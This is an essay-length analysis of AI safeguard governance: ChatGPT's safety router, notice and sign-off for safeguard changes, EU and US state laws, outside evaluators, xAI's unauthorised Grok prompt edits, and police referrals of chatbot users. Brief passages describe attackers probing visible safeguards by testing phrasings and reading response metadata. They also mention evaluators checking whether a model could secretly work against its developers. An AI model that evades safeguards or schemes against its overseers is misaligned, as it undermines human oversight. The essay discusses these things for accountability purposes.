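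The Decoder read Turley's statement as extending the safeguard from acute distress to anything sensitive or emotional. That may be too strong, since the September post already referred to "some sensitive conversations" and gave acute distress only as an example. But a reader would naturally take the example as a guide to how serious a conversation had to be, and "emotional topics" covers much more than acute distress.

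In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025), a pseudonymous user, examined 48 of their own exchanges. The model Lex had chosen answered a plain request to condense the last reply, but a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety" answered when Lex added praise and a pet name to the same request. This is weak evidence about how the router usually behaved, because one person's conversations aren't a representative sample and the earlier messages might have affected the result. Still, outsiders could not tell whether the switch was a false positive under a narrow rule or a correct result under a broad one, because OpenAI had not published the rule in enough detail.

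#### The label

OpenAI labeled some of the switched replies. In Diana's (2025) forum thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, another user quoted an OpenAI help page about a note reading "Used GPT-5". The note explained that ChatGPT sends some sensitive conversations to models that take extra care. A third user replied that the mobile app didn't show the note and that the desktop site hid it behind a small icon. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* reported such labels on both the app and the desktop site, so the display may have varied.

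The same help page warned that a model's answer about which model it is "can be mistaken or generic". Yet Turley had told users to find out by asking, and OpenAI repeated that advice on 3 October. The label was the reliable notice, but some users couldn't find it.

Users could see from the label that a switch had happened, but the reason it gave was too general to dispute. Neither Turley's statement nor the October release note offered a way to appeal.

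#### The explanation that came later

OpenAI published a much better rationale on 27 October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o where users showed serious mental health symptoms, 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI organised the comparison itself, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Still, if GPT-4o handled a suicidal person's message that much worse, overriding the user's choice of model was reasonable.

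OpenAI also estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thinking, and 0.03% showed heightened emotional attachment. Even with no overlap, that is fewer than one message in a thousand. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that a detector for something so rare has to tolerate some false positives to be useful. It didn't publish how many messages the router had moved or how many of those came from people in difficulty.

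Many people who see such a label may therefore be perfectly well, and developers should word it with that in mind. Lex complained that OpenAI's justification implicitly treated every rerouted user as a possible crisis case. A developer could instead use the label to explain that the system is cautious and often wrong, and include a link for reporting mistakes.

#### The position in 2026

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, ending the quarrel over the model. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* quotes Altman promising "plenty of notice" before any withdrawal. OpenAI announced the date on 29 January, fifteen days ahead. By June, the company said models would generally remain in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor was released.

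Paying users can choose in settings whether the fast "Instant" option switches to a slower one for harder questions. OpenAI describes this as a reasoning setting, so it may not turn off safety routing. TechRadar's *ChatGPT n’utilise pas une seule IA*, about an earlier redesign of the model menu, warned that a different model might still answer without explicit notice.

A newer safeguard makes it harder for users to work out why they got an answer. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user said earlier. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them in later conversations if they bear on a serious risk of self-harm or violence. A remark on Monday could therefore lead to a guarded reply on Thursday. Users can read and delete ChatGPT's ordinary memories of them, but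 the announcement describes no such control over safety summaries. OpenAI also says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Using them there would add new harms to the safeguard's mandate, and users would need to be told of that decision even though OpenAI has already mentioned the possibility.

### The argument for secrecy

Developers sometimes argue that safeguards should be hidden because people can probe visible ones and find ways to evade them.

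Notices do help attackers. If an attacker tries twenty phrasings and sees a notice on nineteen, they know which one got through. But hiding the notice doesn't prevent probing. Lex identified the answering model from technical data that accompanied ChatGPT's replies, and an attacker could also check suspicious answers against reliable ones. Secrecy may fool a student with an essay due more reliably than a determined attacker, who has more time and skill for these checks.

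The second premise depends on how much a user learns from each attempt and what consequences it brings. A notice that the system flagged a message doesn't identify which words triggered the flag. The developer can limit repeated attempts, suspend accounts, retrain the classifier or, as Anthropic does for some biology requests, charge for blocked messages. Some safeguards also attract few attempts to evade them. Most people who write to a chatbot in despair aren't trying to get around its router, although someone might disguise a question about suicide methods as research for a novel. The premise is much more convincing for safeguards against biological weapons.

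A developer can reveal some facts about a safeguard and keep others secret, so the conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises hold. Tax authorities publish what counts as taxable income and what the penalties are, but not how they choose which returns to audit. OpenAI could have done the same with ChatGPT's router.

| Fact about the safeguard | Example for a router | Publish it? |
|---|---|---|
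| Existence | ChatGPT sometimes overrides the user's choice of model | Yes |
| Scope | It does so for signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania | Yes |
| Effect | Another named model answers that one message | Yes |
| Detection method | The signals that the classifier looks for | Not necessarily |
| Threshold | The score at which the switch happens | Not necessarily |

A developer may need to delay notifying a particular user, for instance while it reports their account to the police, but it can still say in its policy that it makes such reports.

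The argument for secrecy is partly right, because any message that a safeguard has acted gives attackers some information, even if the detection method remains secret. When a phrasing fails, attackers try similar ones. The developer then has to block those as well, which also affects innocent people who use them. Anthropic expected more false positives for this reason when it made the Fable 5 safeguard visible.

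Suppose a hidden safeguard would weaken 100 legitimate answers a day and a visible one would affect 300. The visible one is probably better, as it was for Fable 5, because the people affected can rephrase or appeal. If the visible one would affect 30,000, the choice is much harder. The developer could then reasonably publish the safeguard's existence, scope and effect but omit the message on each answer. Users would know that a weakened answer was possible, though not when they had received one. A developer that wants this arrangement should show evidence of how many more legitimate answers the visible safeguard would affect, and set a date to review the decision.

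### Acting first in an emergency

Advance notice is sometimes dangerous. If testers find a phrasing on Friday that gets pathogen instructions out of a model, the developer should block it on Friday. The following rule would allow that without letting the exception become permanent:

1. The developer may skip advance notice if the harm could plausibly happen before the notice period ends.
2. Affected users see a message from the first day, unless the message would itself reveal the flaw.
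3. Within seven days, the developer publishes the existence, scope and effect of the change. It can withhold the phrasing and the detection method.
4. If it misses that date, the change lapses, unless someone outside the team that made it grants an extension with a new date.

The seven-day deadline for notifying users is a judgement call. California gives large developers 30 days to publish a modified safety framework, but a new framework doesn't usually interrupt anyone's work on the day it takes effect, as a safeguard update can. Whatever the period, the developer has to set the date for notice at the start, because there will nearly always be a reason to wait another week.

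The exception wouldn't have covered ChatGPT's router. OpenAI had announced its plan 25 days before users noticed the switches, so it had no secret to protect and enough time to prepare an explanation for the first day.

### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online intermediaries such as social networks and web hosts, requires several kinds of notice. Under Article 14, a provider's terms must describe in clear, plain and unambiguous language any restrictions on what users may post, including the tools it uses to moderate content and any decisions it leaves to algorithms. The provider must also inform users of any significant change to the terms, but the article sets no minimum notice period.

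Article 17 requires a hosting service, which stores information at a user's request, to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" each time it restricts a user because their content is illegal or breaks its terms. This applies if it removes or demotes a post, cuts off payments, or suspends its service or the user's account. Demotion means leaving a post up but showing it to fewer people, often without the poster realising. This is quite similar to an AI system secretly weakening its answer.

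Suppose a social network removes a woman's photograph of her mastectomy scar. Article 17 requires it to tell her that it removed the photograph, where and for how long the removal applies, and what facts it relied on. It must also say whether it used automation to detect the photograph or make the decision, and how she can challenge the decision. It has to name the term she supposedly broke and explain why it thinks the photograph broke it, rather than say only that she broke the community standards. If the network has her contact details, she must receive this statement by the time the restriction begins. The reasons must be specific enough for her to challenge the decision effectively, which is a good test for any safeguard. Article 17 doesn't require the network to reveal the detector's threshold.

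#### How far the Act reaches chatbots

Parliament and the Council wrote these articles with posts in mind, so they are hard to apply to chatbots. Publicly shared conversations and custom chatbots in a public gallery look like ordinary hosting. Whether a private chat counts as hosting is debatable, because the company stores what the user types, but its main service is to generate text the user didn't provide. A chatbot that searches the web may also count as a search engine. Article 14 could then apply, but Article 17 covers only hosting services.

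Even if a private chat counts as hosting, Article 17 would probably not have covered ChatGPT's safety routing. A provider must give reasons when it claims that a user's content is illegal or breaks its terms, and writing about despair does neither. Many classifier fallbacks would probably fall outside the article for the same reason, since Anthropic says that a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke its policy. A user whose account OpenAI closed for fraud would have a stronger claim to a statement of reasons than one whose innocent messages went to another model for months.

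Developers can adopt the standard voluntarily. A notice to the farmer might explain that a weaker model answered only this message, that an automated classifier flagged it as a request to grow a dangerous agent, and that he can ask for human review. An attacker would learn little more from this notice than from the usual fallback label.

### Whether people can follow the changes

Advance publication works only if people read what developers publish. For *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies and found 3,463 sentence-level edits between consecutive versions. OpenAI alone had 22 versions between February 2021 and June 2025, about one every two and a half months. They averaged 2,797 words, so someone who read them all would have read more than 60,000 words.

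The policies were also hard to read. By 2025, understanding the typical policy took nearly sixteen years of schooling, by a standard readability formula, and about three-quarters of its sentences contained a vague word such as "might" or "sometimes". Companies often put the details in other documents. Anthropic, for example, had 24 related help articles.

Tao and colleagues measured documents but did not test readers, and they excluded usage policies. They cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of letting companies train models on their data. Some of the others may not have minded, but many participants misunderstood what opting out or asking for deletion would do.

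The routing case gives a little evidence about whether users actually read notices. OpenAI had mentioned the plan in the subtitle of a blog post, but many subscribers still learned of it from replies that sounded wrong. We can't tell from the forums how many others knew, because people who had read the post and accepted the plan would have had no reason to complain.

Sending more announcements would probably leave users less informed, because people stop opening them. Developers can save direct messages for changes that affect what a user can do or what may happen to their account, and record minor corrections, such as punctuation fixes, only in the log. They can also group routine changes under a few fixed dates a year. The five weeks' notice Anthropic gave before its November 2026 policy took effect is useful to a company with a lawyer to read the policy, but a casual user would get more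 from one sentence beside the affected answer.

The developer could easily test whether that sentence works. It could survey a few hundred people whose messages it had switched to another model, asking which model answered them and why, and rewrite the notice if most of them didn't know.

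## Getting independent sign-off

Users who are notified of a change can object, but the developer can still go ahead. Independent sign-off adds someone who can stop the change, because it doesn't take effect until they approve it.

### Four questions about a reviewer

Developers describe many kinds of reviewer as independent. How independent a reviewer is depends on who appointed them, who pays them, what they can see, and whether they can refuse to sign off.

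A developer that chooses its own reviewer can pick a lenient one. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that experts worry about this at Anthropic and OpenAI, which select their own outside evaluators. A developer can also exclude a reviewer. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

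Payment is a problem mainly when the reviewer has more to lose than the fee. Anthropic will pay directly for evaluations by Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, so a harsh report could put a much larger relationship at risk. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. METR, a non-profit, states in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for this work, but it uses access and tokens (the units in which developers meter the use of a model) that the companies provide and could withdraw.

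To judge whether a safeguard has grown, a reviewer needs to see the old and new rules, the harm cited to justify the change, and a sample of the requests that only the new version blocks. The sample is the hardest part to get. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff can now use Anthropic's internal systems much as the company's own risk assessors do, but can't see customer data. A reviewer with that access could run invented requests through both versions of a classifier but couldn't check what happened to real users. The developer could supply real requests with the personal details removed.

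Reviewers also learn a lot from staff, but staff may be afraid to talk to them. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but one of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak up.

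The last question is whether the reviewer can withhold approval as well as criticise. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. A month later, Anthropic cited the risk report to justify restricting AI development work on Fable 5. METR's criticism doesn't show that the danger was small, since METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked ways in which AI could speed up research. But METR could not require Anthropic to find better evidence before relying on the report.

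### Two separate rulings

A reviewer should rule separately on whether a change is within the safeguard's mandate and whether it is a good change.

Suppose a developer wants its biological-weapons classifier to also block instructions for making methamphetamine. A panel hears that home laboratories catch fire, that hardly anyone has a legitimate need for the instructions, and that the new rule would block very few innocent requests. If the developer asks only whether the change is a good one, the panel will probably say yes without considering whether a classifier built to prevent catastrophes should also deal with illegal drugs.

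A year later, the developer proposes to block advice on growing cannabis. The next panel compares this with the methamphetamine rule and judges it a small step. A third panel considers reporting drug-related requests to the police. Each panel may be right about the benefits of the change it reviewed, but the developer now has a safeguard that enforces drug law without anyone having decided that it should.

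With two rulings, the first panel would have had to write down that methamphetamine was outside the mandate. The possible outcomes are:

| | Good change | Bad change |
|---|---|---|
| Within the mandate | Approve it | Reject or redesign it |
| Outside the mandate | Refer it to whoever can enlarge the mandate | Reject it |

When a proposal gets only a single ruling, a useful change outside the mandate gets through unexamined, because its benefits are real and nobody has a reason to object. A change found to be outside the mandate can still go ahead, but the proposal must first go to people with the authority to give the safeguard a second job, who then have to announce and defend that job.

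Separate rulings also protect ordinary maintenance from careless accusations of mandate creep. For example, a biologist annoyed by the wide safety margin on Fable 5 at launch had good reason to complain that it hindered their work, but not that it exceeded the safeguard's mandate.

Reviewers should rule on the mandate first, in writing, because those who already like a change will be tempted to find that the mandate already covered it. Different people can also make the two rulings, since comparing a rule with its baseline takes careful reading, while estimating how many students it will block takes data and some knowledge of biology.

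### Comparing the available reviewers

| Reviewer | Who appoints and pays | What they usually see | Power over a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second internal team | The developer | Nearly everything | Can refuse, but senior managers can overrule it |
| Company safety board or trust | The company, under its own governing documents | What it asks for | Can delay or refuse if its charter allows |
| Outside auditor | Usually the developer | What a contract or law allows | Reports, but rarely has a veto |
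| Standing body such as Meta's Oversight Board | The company, through a separate trust | Appeals from users and the company's account of them | Binding on single cases, advisory on rules |
| Regulator | The government | What the law lets it demand | Depends on the law |
| Court | The state | Evidence from the parties | Can forbid or order a change, but only if somebody sues |

A second internal team is the fastest and best informed of these, and its approval is enough for updates that clarify a safeguard or cover new routes to the same harm. But it can't independently approve a change that benefits the whole company. Employees who own shares in Anthropic gain from a safeguard that hinders competitors, for example, so none of them could have independently approved the Fable 5 restriction on AI development.

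There is some evidence that a company board can refuse. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said that its requests for information had caused other delays and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger oversight of OpenAI, finds this encouraging but notes that outsiders don't know when or why the committee acted. It also sees signs that OpenAI's non-profit parent may not be supervising the company as independently as intended. Kolter's testimony was about model releases, so it doesn't show whether the committee would examine a new clause in a usage policy. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed from such decisions, because its main power is to elect members of the company's board.

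Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has to carry out the board's ruling on a particular post unless that would break the law, but it can reject the board's advice about the underlying rule. A similar body for a chatbot could overturn the decision against the farmer who asked about anthrax, but it couldn't stop the developer from adopting an overly broad rule.

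Regulators can be a much stronger check. In the nuclear and medical-device industries, they must approve some changes before those changes take effect. No American regulator has that power over the rules of a chatbot's safeguards, and the laws that states passed in 2026 don't create it.

A developer that wants to extend a safeguard to a new harm, protected interest, beneficiary or action needs at least the approval of a board that has explicit power to refuse and is advised by someone from outside the company. If the company itself is the beneficiary, the outsider should hold the veto.

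### What the 2026 laws and pledges cover

#### Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The threshold for qualifying is $500 million in annual revenue.

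The law does well on three of the four questions. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signature, lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. But neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, although the developer may insist that this happen on its own premises and that the auditor take no notes. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

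However, the auditor can't block a change, and an annual audit will usually come after the change has taken effect. The audit's scope is also narrow. Auditors check whether the developer follows its framework for catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Developers must also list any general restrictions on use when they release a new or substantially modified model. An auditor would check that the list exists, but not whether each restriction belongs on it.

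If a framework promised a classifier against biological weapons, the auditor would want to know whether the classifier was strong enough. One that had expanded to cover ordinary biology might even look more compliant.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the law with the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms and search engines. Those audits are a better model for user-facing safeguards because they cover the platforms' duties towards users, including the duty to apply restrictions proportionately and with regard for users' rights. An auditor can therefore ask whether a restriction goes too far.

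#### California

California's SB 813 covers a wider range of AI risks but doesn't require developers to hire an independent verifier. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set out how it will designate "independent verification organizations". These bodies will assess the risks of AI systems, and the definition isn't limited to catastrophic risks. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

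The law does give developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. A developer would naturally ask the auditor to look for harms that people might sue over. A student who can't get help with a biology essay is unlikely to sue, so the auditor may give over-blocking little attention.

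AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers from 1 January 2029 without joining a public register. Registered auditors can't seek a job with a company while auditing it, and they must turn down work if a financial or personal interest would impair their judgement. These rules help to answer the questions about appointment and payment, but they don't require anyone to commission an audit. In MLex (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum calls the two California laws a first step towards future audit requirements, so this gap may narrow.

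#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices.

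The companies and evaluators then argued about who would control what the evaluators could publish. Sources told Reuters that both companies wanted strict control until early October. Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

The agreement that Anthropic announced on 15 October gives six METR employees office space, company hardware and broad access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Newer partners get weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in the company's August risk report.

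OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

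These arrangements are serious, but they don't address mandate creep. OpenAI's first assessments cover the alignment of its models and the safeguards on them during training and internal use. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether a model could secretly work against its developers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already described outside assessments as a way to check claims about critical capabilities and mitigations. Evaluators with that job look for safeguards that are too weak.

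Extending the job wouldn't be difficult, because SecureBio already knows enough biology to judge whether a new classifier rule concerns weapons or merely biology. Anthropic could give it the last year's changes to the classifier's rules and a sample of blocked requests, and ask it to rule on each change.

### The unauthorised changes to Grok

Even a well-chosen reviewer can't help if staff can bypass them. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company's chatbot on X, Grok, receives before each conversation. Grok then began raising the unfounded claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that the edit was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process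 for prompt changes.

A similar incident had happened three months earlier, in February, when an instruction told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation, according to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*. An engineering lead at xAI blamed a rogue employee, and the company removed the instruction after users pointed it out. This earlier edit is closer to mandate creep, because guidance about which sources to trust had begun to protect the company's founder.

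After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub with a changelog and to add checks so that employees couldn't edit a prompt without review. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI also planned a round-the-clock team to catch problems its automated systems missed. xAI didn't specify what the new checks were.

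xAI published the prompts, but its remedies didn't prevent another failure. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the company later had to undo changes to the prompt. Either those changes bypassed review, which means the new checks didn't work, or reviewers approved a bad change, which tighter controls on who can edit the prompt wouldn't have prevented.

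The software that delivers the prompt can reject any edit that lacks a second person's approval, which would stop an employee from acting alone. This rule can stop a bad edit that the company wants only if the second person is able to refuse their employer. All of xAI's remedies left approval to its own staff. Members of the public could comment on the published prompts but couldn't block them.

### Newzbin2: an expansion that a judge approved

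An English judge, about as independent as a reviewer can be, once approved a large expansion of a safeguard. The internet provider BT had built a filter, Cleanfeed, to block its customers' access to images of child abuse. Six film studios asked the High Court to make BT use the same technology against Newzbin2, a website that helped people find pirated films. The studios had already won a judgment against the original site, but it had disappeared and come back offshore under a different name.

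Mr Justice Arnold granted the injunction on 28 July 2011. According to *NewzBin2* (Meale, 2011), it was the first against an internet provider under section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act. BT had argued that the order would amount to general monitoring of its customers and violate the right to free expression. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the judge rejected both arguments and found the order proportionate. A digest of the case, *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*, adds that BT had publicly said it could prevent other abuse of its systems and could not now deny it.

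BT's success in blocking one harm made it harder for the company to refuse to block another. An AI developer that advertises how precisely its classifiers can recognise dangerous biology may one day face the same argument from a film studio that wants other material blocked.

In 2014, in a case brought by the owner of the Cartier brand, the same judge ordered internet providers to block websites that sold counterfeit goods. Section 97A covers only copyright, so he relied on the court's general power to grant injunctions. The order extended website blocking, which had first been used to protect children and then films, to luxury watches.

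The Newzbin2 order does well on all four questions. The state appointed and paid the judge, who saw evidence from both sides, could have refused, and gave public reasons. The order clearly went beyond Cleanfeed's original purpose, but it wasn't mandate creep, because a court openly decided on the new use.

Critics nevertheless call it function creep. Koops's definition requires a change that nobody sufficiently acknowledges, which is hard to apply here because the judgment was published and reported in the news. The critics have a stronger case about the whole sequence of orders. Arnold had to decide whether the law allowed this order against this provider. Nobody in the case, including him, had to decide whether Britain should have a general system for blocking websites, although each order brought one closer.

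The people whose access was at stake also had little part in the case, which was mainly between the studios and BT. Casemine's *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation & Ors v. British Telecommunications Plc* records that a man claiming to be a BT subscriber appeared as a third party, but only after the court had decided to make an order and was settling its terms.

Sign-off can therefore establish who authorised an expansion and on what grounds. It doesn't show that the expansion was wise or authorise the next one. A reviewer can make these limits clear by stating exactly what the approval covers and inviting somebody to argue for the users the expansion will disadvantage. If a later proposer cites the approval as a precedent, the new reviewer should still make both rulings afresh.

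### When there is no time for a full review

Developers can fairly object that review is too slow for some harms. SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) dates the Newzbin2 hearing to late June 2011. The judgment came a month later, which is quick for a court, but the judge didn't settle the terms of the order until 26 October. Four months is too long to wait before blocking a phrasing that gets pathogen instructions out of a model.

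Approval can be provisional, however, and this is easier when reviewers rule separately on whether a change is within the mandate and whether it is a good change. The first ruling usually requires only the baseline and the proposed rule, so an on-call reviewer from another team could make it in an hour. The second takes longer because someone has to count the false positives, but a rule found to be within the mandate can run in the meantime.

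Suppose testers report the phrasing on Friday evening. The on-call reviewer confirms that blocking it serves the original purpose, and the block starts that night. The following week, a full review shows that the block also catches questions from vaccine researchers, so the team narrows it. The provisional approval should have an expiry date in case the full review never happens.

A harder case is an emergency outside the mandate. During an epidemic, a developer might want the weapons classifier to block recipes for a fake cure that is poisoning people. The on-call reviewer could allow this for a few days, but should record it as a temporary expansion and refer it to the board. Otherwise the next team will assume that blocking false medical claims was always part of the classifier's mandate.

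Some classifiers need new patches every few days, and approving each one would exhaust the reviewers. Reviewers could instead approve a category of patches in advance, such as those that block new phrasings of requests the rules already forbid, as long as total false positives stay below a fixed limit. Any patch that extends the classifier to a new subject or pushes the total over the limit would need its own approval.

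Provisional approval makes a safeguard harder to refuse, because it is already running when the full review happens. If a reviewer withdraws it and somebody then gets hurt, people will blame the reviewer, but few will notice the students who are no longer blocked. A developer can at least publish how many provisional approvals it has granted and how many the full review later rejected. If the reviewers have approved two hundred changes and rejected none, it's more likely that they don't feel able to refuse than that the staff are proposing unusually good changes.

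## Reversing changes and catching gradual expansion

Approving an uncertain change is less risky if someone can undo it later. But a reviewer who is told that the developer can always switch a safeguard off should ask what else the developer would have to undo, because people may by then depend on the safeguard or have been harmed by it.

### What it takes to undo a change

Technical reversal means restoring the old rules or software. If the developer kept the previous version of a classifier, an engineer can bring it back in minutes. Removing a behaviour the model learned in training takes much longer, because the developer has to either retrain the model or return to an older one and lose the newer model's other improvements.

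Institutional reversal means freeing people and organisations from their reliance on a safeguard. Suppose that for two years a developer's biological-weapons classifier has read each user's last thirty conversations together, and the developer now wants to stop this. Five employees work full-time reviewing what it flags, a university signed its contract partly because the developer promised this check, and the company's safety framework cites it. An engineer can switch the check off in minutes, but somebody has to find the employees other work, renegotiate with the university and rewrite the framework, so the check will probably stay. A developer can avoid much of this trouble by keeping a new safeguard out of contracts until it has passed a review, and by borrowing reviewers from other teams at first.

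Even a complete reversal leaves some effects in place:

| Action | How the developer can undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a request to a weaker model | Switch the classifier off | A worse answer that the user relied on |
| Suspending an account | Restore access | A missed deadline |
| Reporting a user to the police | Tell the police it was a mistake | A search, an arrest or a police record |

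Suspensions are fairly easy to make reversible because, unlike a report to the police, they can have an end date. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* describes temporary suspensions that OpenAI may impose on people who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI emails the user the reason, the length of the suspension and any steps they can take, and the user can appeal. Even if nobody acts on the appeal, the user can sign in again when the suspension ends, unless another restriction applies.

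### Reporting users to the police

#### OpenAI

In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it might report users to the police for threatening other people. A small team would review conversations in which someone seemed to be planning harm, and could refer cases involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to the statement Al-Sibai quoted in Futurism. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* adds that OpenAI was not referring cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy.

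Referrals were rare at the time, about 15 to 30 a year according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, staff went through about ten cases to decide the threshold for referral. The investigations team wanted to report far more people. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company worried about the distress an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family.

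One of the users OpenAI didn't report was Jesse Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's automated tools flagged her account in June 2025 for descriptions of gun violence. Harrison Dupré recounts in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that several reviewers wanted to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided only to close the account. She opened another one. In February 2026, according to police and press reports, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

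That month, OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that it had changed its criteria and would now report such an account. According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, OpenAI said it had refined the criteria over several months with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The new criteria take more account of users who never discuss a target, a method or a time.

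Under its current standard, published in *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026), OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The 2025 wording required a threat of *serious physical* harm and said only that OpenAI *may* refer it. In the newer text, potentially serious harm triggers an in-depth investigation, so dropping "serious physical" from the referral standard may matter less than it seems to. The flexible criteria probably matter more, because a reviewer can now report somebody who has not described a plan.

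On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. If the Journal's figure is right, that three-month total is more than six times what OpenAI used to make in a busy year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The rise could reflect looser criteria, more users, better detection or more dangerous conversations. OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing the figures that would show how often it was wrong.

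In one of the cases OpenAI linked to, a Brazilian farmer allegedly used ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but if the accusation is false, it led to a wrongful detention that can't be undone.

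#### Anthropic

Anthropic's summaries of its 2025 privacy policy revisions list no change to disclosures to the authorities. The wording changed in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, according to ConductAtlas's line-by-line comparison with the January version. Under the January version, Anthropic could disclose data if it determined that disclosure was necessary to protect any person's health and safety. Under the July version, it can do so if it believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably needed to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Another clause allows disclosure to protect the rights, property and safety of Anthropic, its users or others, and doesn't require the harm to be serious.

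Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* summarises this as "added clarity around when data may be shared with third parties". This is defensible because the January text also permitted any disclosure the law allowed. But a user who read the old text would have thought mainly of danger to people, and the new text also mentions property. A good log would have quoted both versions so that readers could judge the description for themselves.

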